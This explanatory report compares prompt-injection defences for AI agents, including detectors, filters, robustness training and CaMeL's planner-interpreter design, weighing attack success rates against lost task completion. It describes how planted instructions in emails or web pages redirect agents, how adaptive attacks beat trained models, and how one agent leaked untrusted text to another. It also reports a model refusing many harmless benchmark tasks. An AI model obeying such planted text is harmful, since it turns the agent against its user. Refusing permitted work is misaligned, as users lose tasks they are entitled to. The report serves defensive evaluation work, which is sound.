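Utility under attack only roughly corresponds to robust accuracy, which assumes the most damaging permitted change to each input. AgentDojo's standard attack uses one fixed wording, although Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark so that others could add adaptive attacks. With a fixed attack, utility can even rise above its level without one. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro agent completed 51.7% of tasks on a newer benchmark without an attack and 57.0% with one. AgentDojo's scores with and without attacks also average over different mixes of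 tasks. Banking makes up 16% of its tasks but 23% of its attack cases, because the bank has more attacker goals than the other environments.

### Defences that misjudge what the agent reads

A detector checks each email, file or web page for planted instructions before the agent uses it. In AgentDojo's original tests, one detector lowered the attack success rate to 8%. However, its false alarms cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack from 69.0% to 41.5% (cited in *The Price of Safety*, 2026). The detector stopped the agent whenever it flagged anything, so a single false alarm made the whole task fail.

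A filter can instead discard the flagged text and let the agent continue, but that text may contain information the agent needs for its task. Li and colleagues observed this with a filter called PromptGuard2 and a GPT-4o agent. Without an attack, the agent completed 60.0% of tasks with the filter and 53.3% without it, so the filter didn't seem to reduce task completion. Under attack, the agent completed 20.8% with the filter and 55.5% without it. The filter lowered the attacker's success rate only from 37.8% to 27.2%.

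Filters also block helpful instructions. A shop's checkout page may tell visitors to log in first, and an agent that ignores that instruction can't buy anything. AgentDojo contains few such instructions, while every AgentDyn task includes at least one. On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed 10% of tasks with a filter called PIGuard and none with the ProtectAI detector.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but 28.0% of adaptive attacks succeeded. PIGuard also reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack, by a quarter to a half on every model they tested.

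Developers can also train the agent's own model to ignore planted instructions while still using the information around them. This can have little effect on how well the agent performs when there is no attack. In *PIPETTE* (2026), a Qwen3.6-27B agent completed 91 of AgentDojo's 97 attack-free tasks before this training and 90 after it. With SecOPD, a competing method, the agent completed 82.

Training methods also differ in how they balance security and usefulness. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method that lowered the attack success rate against a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0% on AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, the model completed 60.0% of tasks without attacks, compared with 45.6% for an about equally robust version trained with an earlier method, SecAlign++. Training longer with SecAlign++ can reduce attack success further but also damages the model's general abilities.

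A trained model offers no guarantee, because it still has to judge each piece of text. Fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a trained model from 2025, 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. According to *SecPO* (2026), the strongest of three adaptive attacks succeeded against it 94.0% of the time. The paper's own training method lowered the highest success rate to 13.3% and kept usefulness about the same on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

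### Designs that restrict what untrusted text can influence

A simple restrictive design makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted text. If an agent asked to summarise emails selects only the tool for reading them, a planted instruction to send an email has no effect. The design lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 7.5%. It fails when the attacker needs only tools that the task also needs, as in 17% of the attack cases.

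CaMeL, a 2025 design, restricts the agent much further. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data. It writes a short computer program that sets out every step.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model does not see what they return.
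3. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, such as finding an address in an email, a separate "quarantined" model does it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before each action, it checks a security policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone who has no right to read it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. Instructions planted in the notes can corrupt the summary, but they can't add a second email, because the program has already been written. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, but it is incomplete, since an instruction planted in a hotel listing could still make the quarantined model recommend that hotel.

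CaMeL loses tasks in three main ways:

- **The right action depends on what the agent reads.** If the user says "do everything on my to-do list" and the list is on a web page, the planning model can't write the steps in advance.
- **The planning model doesn't know what the data will look like.** It has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any. Developers can avoid much of this loss by describing each tool's output format beforehand.
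- **The policy forbids a legitimate action.** To send a friend $50 using the payment details on the friend's website, the agent has to let untrusted data decide where money goes.

A better classifier could correct a filter's false alarm on a particular email. But CaMeL fails some tasks because of the same rule that makes it secure. A better planning model could write more flexible programs, but it still couldn't include an action that nobody can foresee from the request.

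### How many tasks CaMeL completes

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL, reports that the system completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. Later tests by other groups mostly found larger drops.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and protected each agent with CaMeL, but left the security policies off. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports reruns on the 16 banking tasks, with and without policies. *SecureClaw* covers all 97 tasks, using an adapted version of the developers' code.

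| Test | Unprotected agent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's developers, AgentDojo | 84% | 77% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5, no policies | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-4.1, no policies | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking, GPT-5.2, no policies | not reported | 66.7% |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, banking, GPT-5.2, with policies | not reported | 37.5% |
| *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | not reported | 29.9% |
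| Li and colleagues, AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% |

Model strength explains part of the spread, because stronger models write programs that anticipate more. GPT-5.2 lost another 29 points when the policies were switched on, though with only 16 tasks the margins of error are more than 20 points either way. An evaluator should therefore treat the seven-point loss as a favourable case and measure the loss again with the model and policies the company intends to use.

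The benefit also varies with the model. With GPT-4.1, CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 36.1% to 0.5%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent copied untrusted text into its instructions to another. A modified version of CaMeL stopped these too, but GPT-4.1 then completed only 24.7% of tasks. With GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded even without CaMeL, so on these figures the company would lose 13 points of usefulness without gaining any security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against that conclusion because large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every leading model examined.

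Some of CaMeL's loss is avoidable. *The LLMbda Calculus* presents a similar agent that can declare which values from untrusted sources it will trust before it reads anything. Using GPT-5.2 with its policies on, it completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL. Its rules are looser, but only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models failed the security test. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes another restrictive design, which lets the agent plan in several rounds. That agent performed about as well as an unprotected one on AgentDojo, and the design's structure caused failures in about 4% of all tasks tested.

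### What a developer's own figures cover

Anthropic tests its models for prompt injection and publishes the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. The card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were a random sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%.

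In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a rate of 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions.

An attack's success can depend more on the conditions than on the model. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed, according to figures VentureBeat reported from the model's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance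 of success, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

These attack success rates don't show how many ordinary tasks an agent fails because of a defence. Outsiders can't measure this for training, because they have no copy of Opus 5 without that training. The effect of safeguards around the model is easier to measure. Anthropic has tested its browser extension under adaptive attack with the model alone, with older safeguards and with improved ones. Running ordinary browser tasks in the same three set-ups would show how much the safeguards reduce the extension's usefulness.

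### Whether the benchmark resembles real requests

Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after starting. The average AgentDojo task takes about 3.5 steps, compared with 7.1 on AgentDyn. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for agents that operate a whole computer averaged 41.1 tool calls, compared with 4.9 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

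AgentDyn isn't a sample of real requests either. Its designers made every task open-ended, which is why CaMeL completed none of them. Ma and colleagues argue that users typically leave details to the agent instead of specifying each action, but they didn't measure how often users do this. Models may also be too familiar with the benchmarks. Li and colleagues think developers have probably trained newer models on AgentDojo's standard attack. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused many of the harmless tasks, perhaps because the tasks resembled attacks.

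The share of open-ended tasks can decide whether CaMeL is worth using. Call a task open-ended if the agent can't plan it from the request alone, and assume that CaMeL completes none of these. Its 77% on AgentDojo then means that it completes about 82.1% of the other tasks. Assume that the unprotected agent completes 84% of both kinds. If a share *q* of real tasks is open-ended, the number of completed tasks that CaMeL loses per 100 is

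$$84 - 82.1\,(1-q)$$

Suppose one task in 1,000 involves a planted instruction, which succeeds 20% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against CaMeL. In 100,000 tasks, CaMeL prevents 20 successful attacks. The last column below shows how many times as harmful as an uncompleted task a successful attack would have to be for CaMeL to break even.

| Open-ended share of real tasks | Tasks CaMeL completes | Tasks lost per 100 | Break-even harm ratio |
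|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 1.9 | 96 |
| 6%, as in AgentDojo | 77% | 7.0 | 350 |
| 25% | 62% | 22.4 | 1,120 |
| 50% | 41% | 43.0 | 2,150 |

If an uncompleted task wastes €5 of the user's time and a successful attack costs €5,000, the ratio is 1,000. CaMeL is then worth using for a company whose requests resemble AgentDojo's, but not for one where a quarter of the requests are open-ended. It stops being worth using when the open-ended share exceeds about 22%.

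Two of the assumptions probably favour opposite sides. Unprotected agents also do worse on open-ended tasks. If they completed only half of these tasks, CaMeL would lose 27 tasks per 100 instead of 43 when 50% of tasks are open-ended, which is still too many at this harm ratio. But attacks are also more likely to succeed on open-ended tasks, so refusing them removes some of the most dangerous tasks. Against an unprotected GPT-4o-mini agent, Ma and colleagues measured a success rate of 87.5% when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and at most 63.9% for other requests.

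The attack share is uncertain too. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* describes the threat as still mostly research demonstrations. But it cites a Google study of public web pages that found 32% more malicious attempts in February 2026 than in November 2025. It also says no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or similar designs.

A company can estimate what share of its requests are open-ended by having people sort a random sample of past requests. The sample should include requests that users gave up on, because a log of completed tasks would leave out those the current agent can't do.

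The company can also have the agent ask the user for approval instead of blocking a task or leaving it unprotected. Some agents that track where data came from do this whenever an action fails a policy check. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore counts these requests alongside completed tasks. If approval takes 20 seconds and doing the task by hand takes ten minutes, asking takes much less of the user's time than refusing. But a user who gets many requests may start approving them without reading them, so the evaluator should also test how often people approve an attacker's action.
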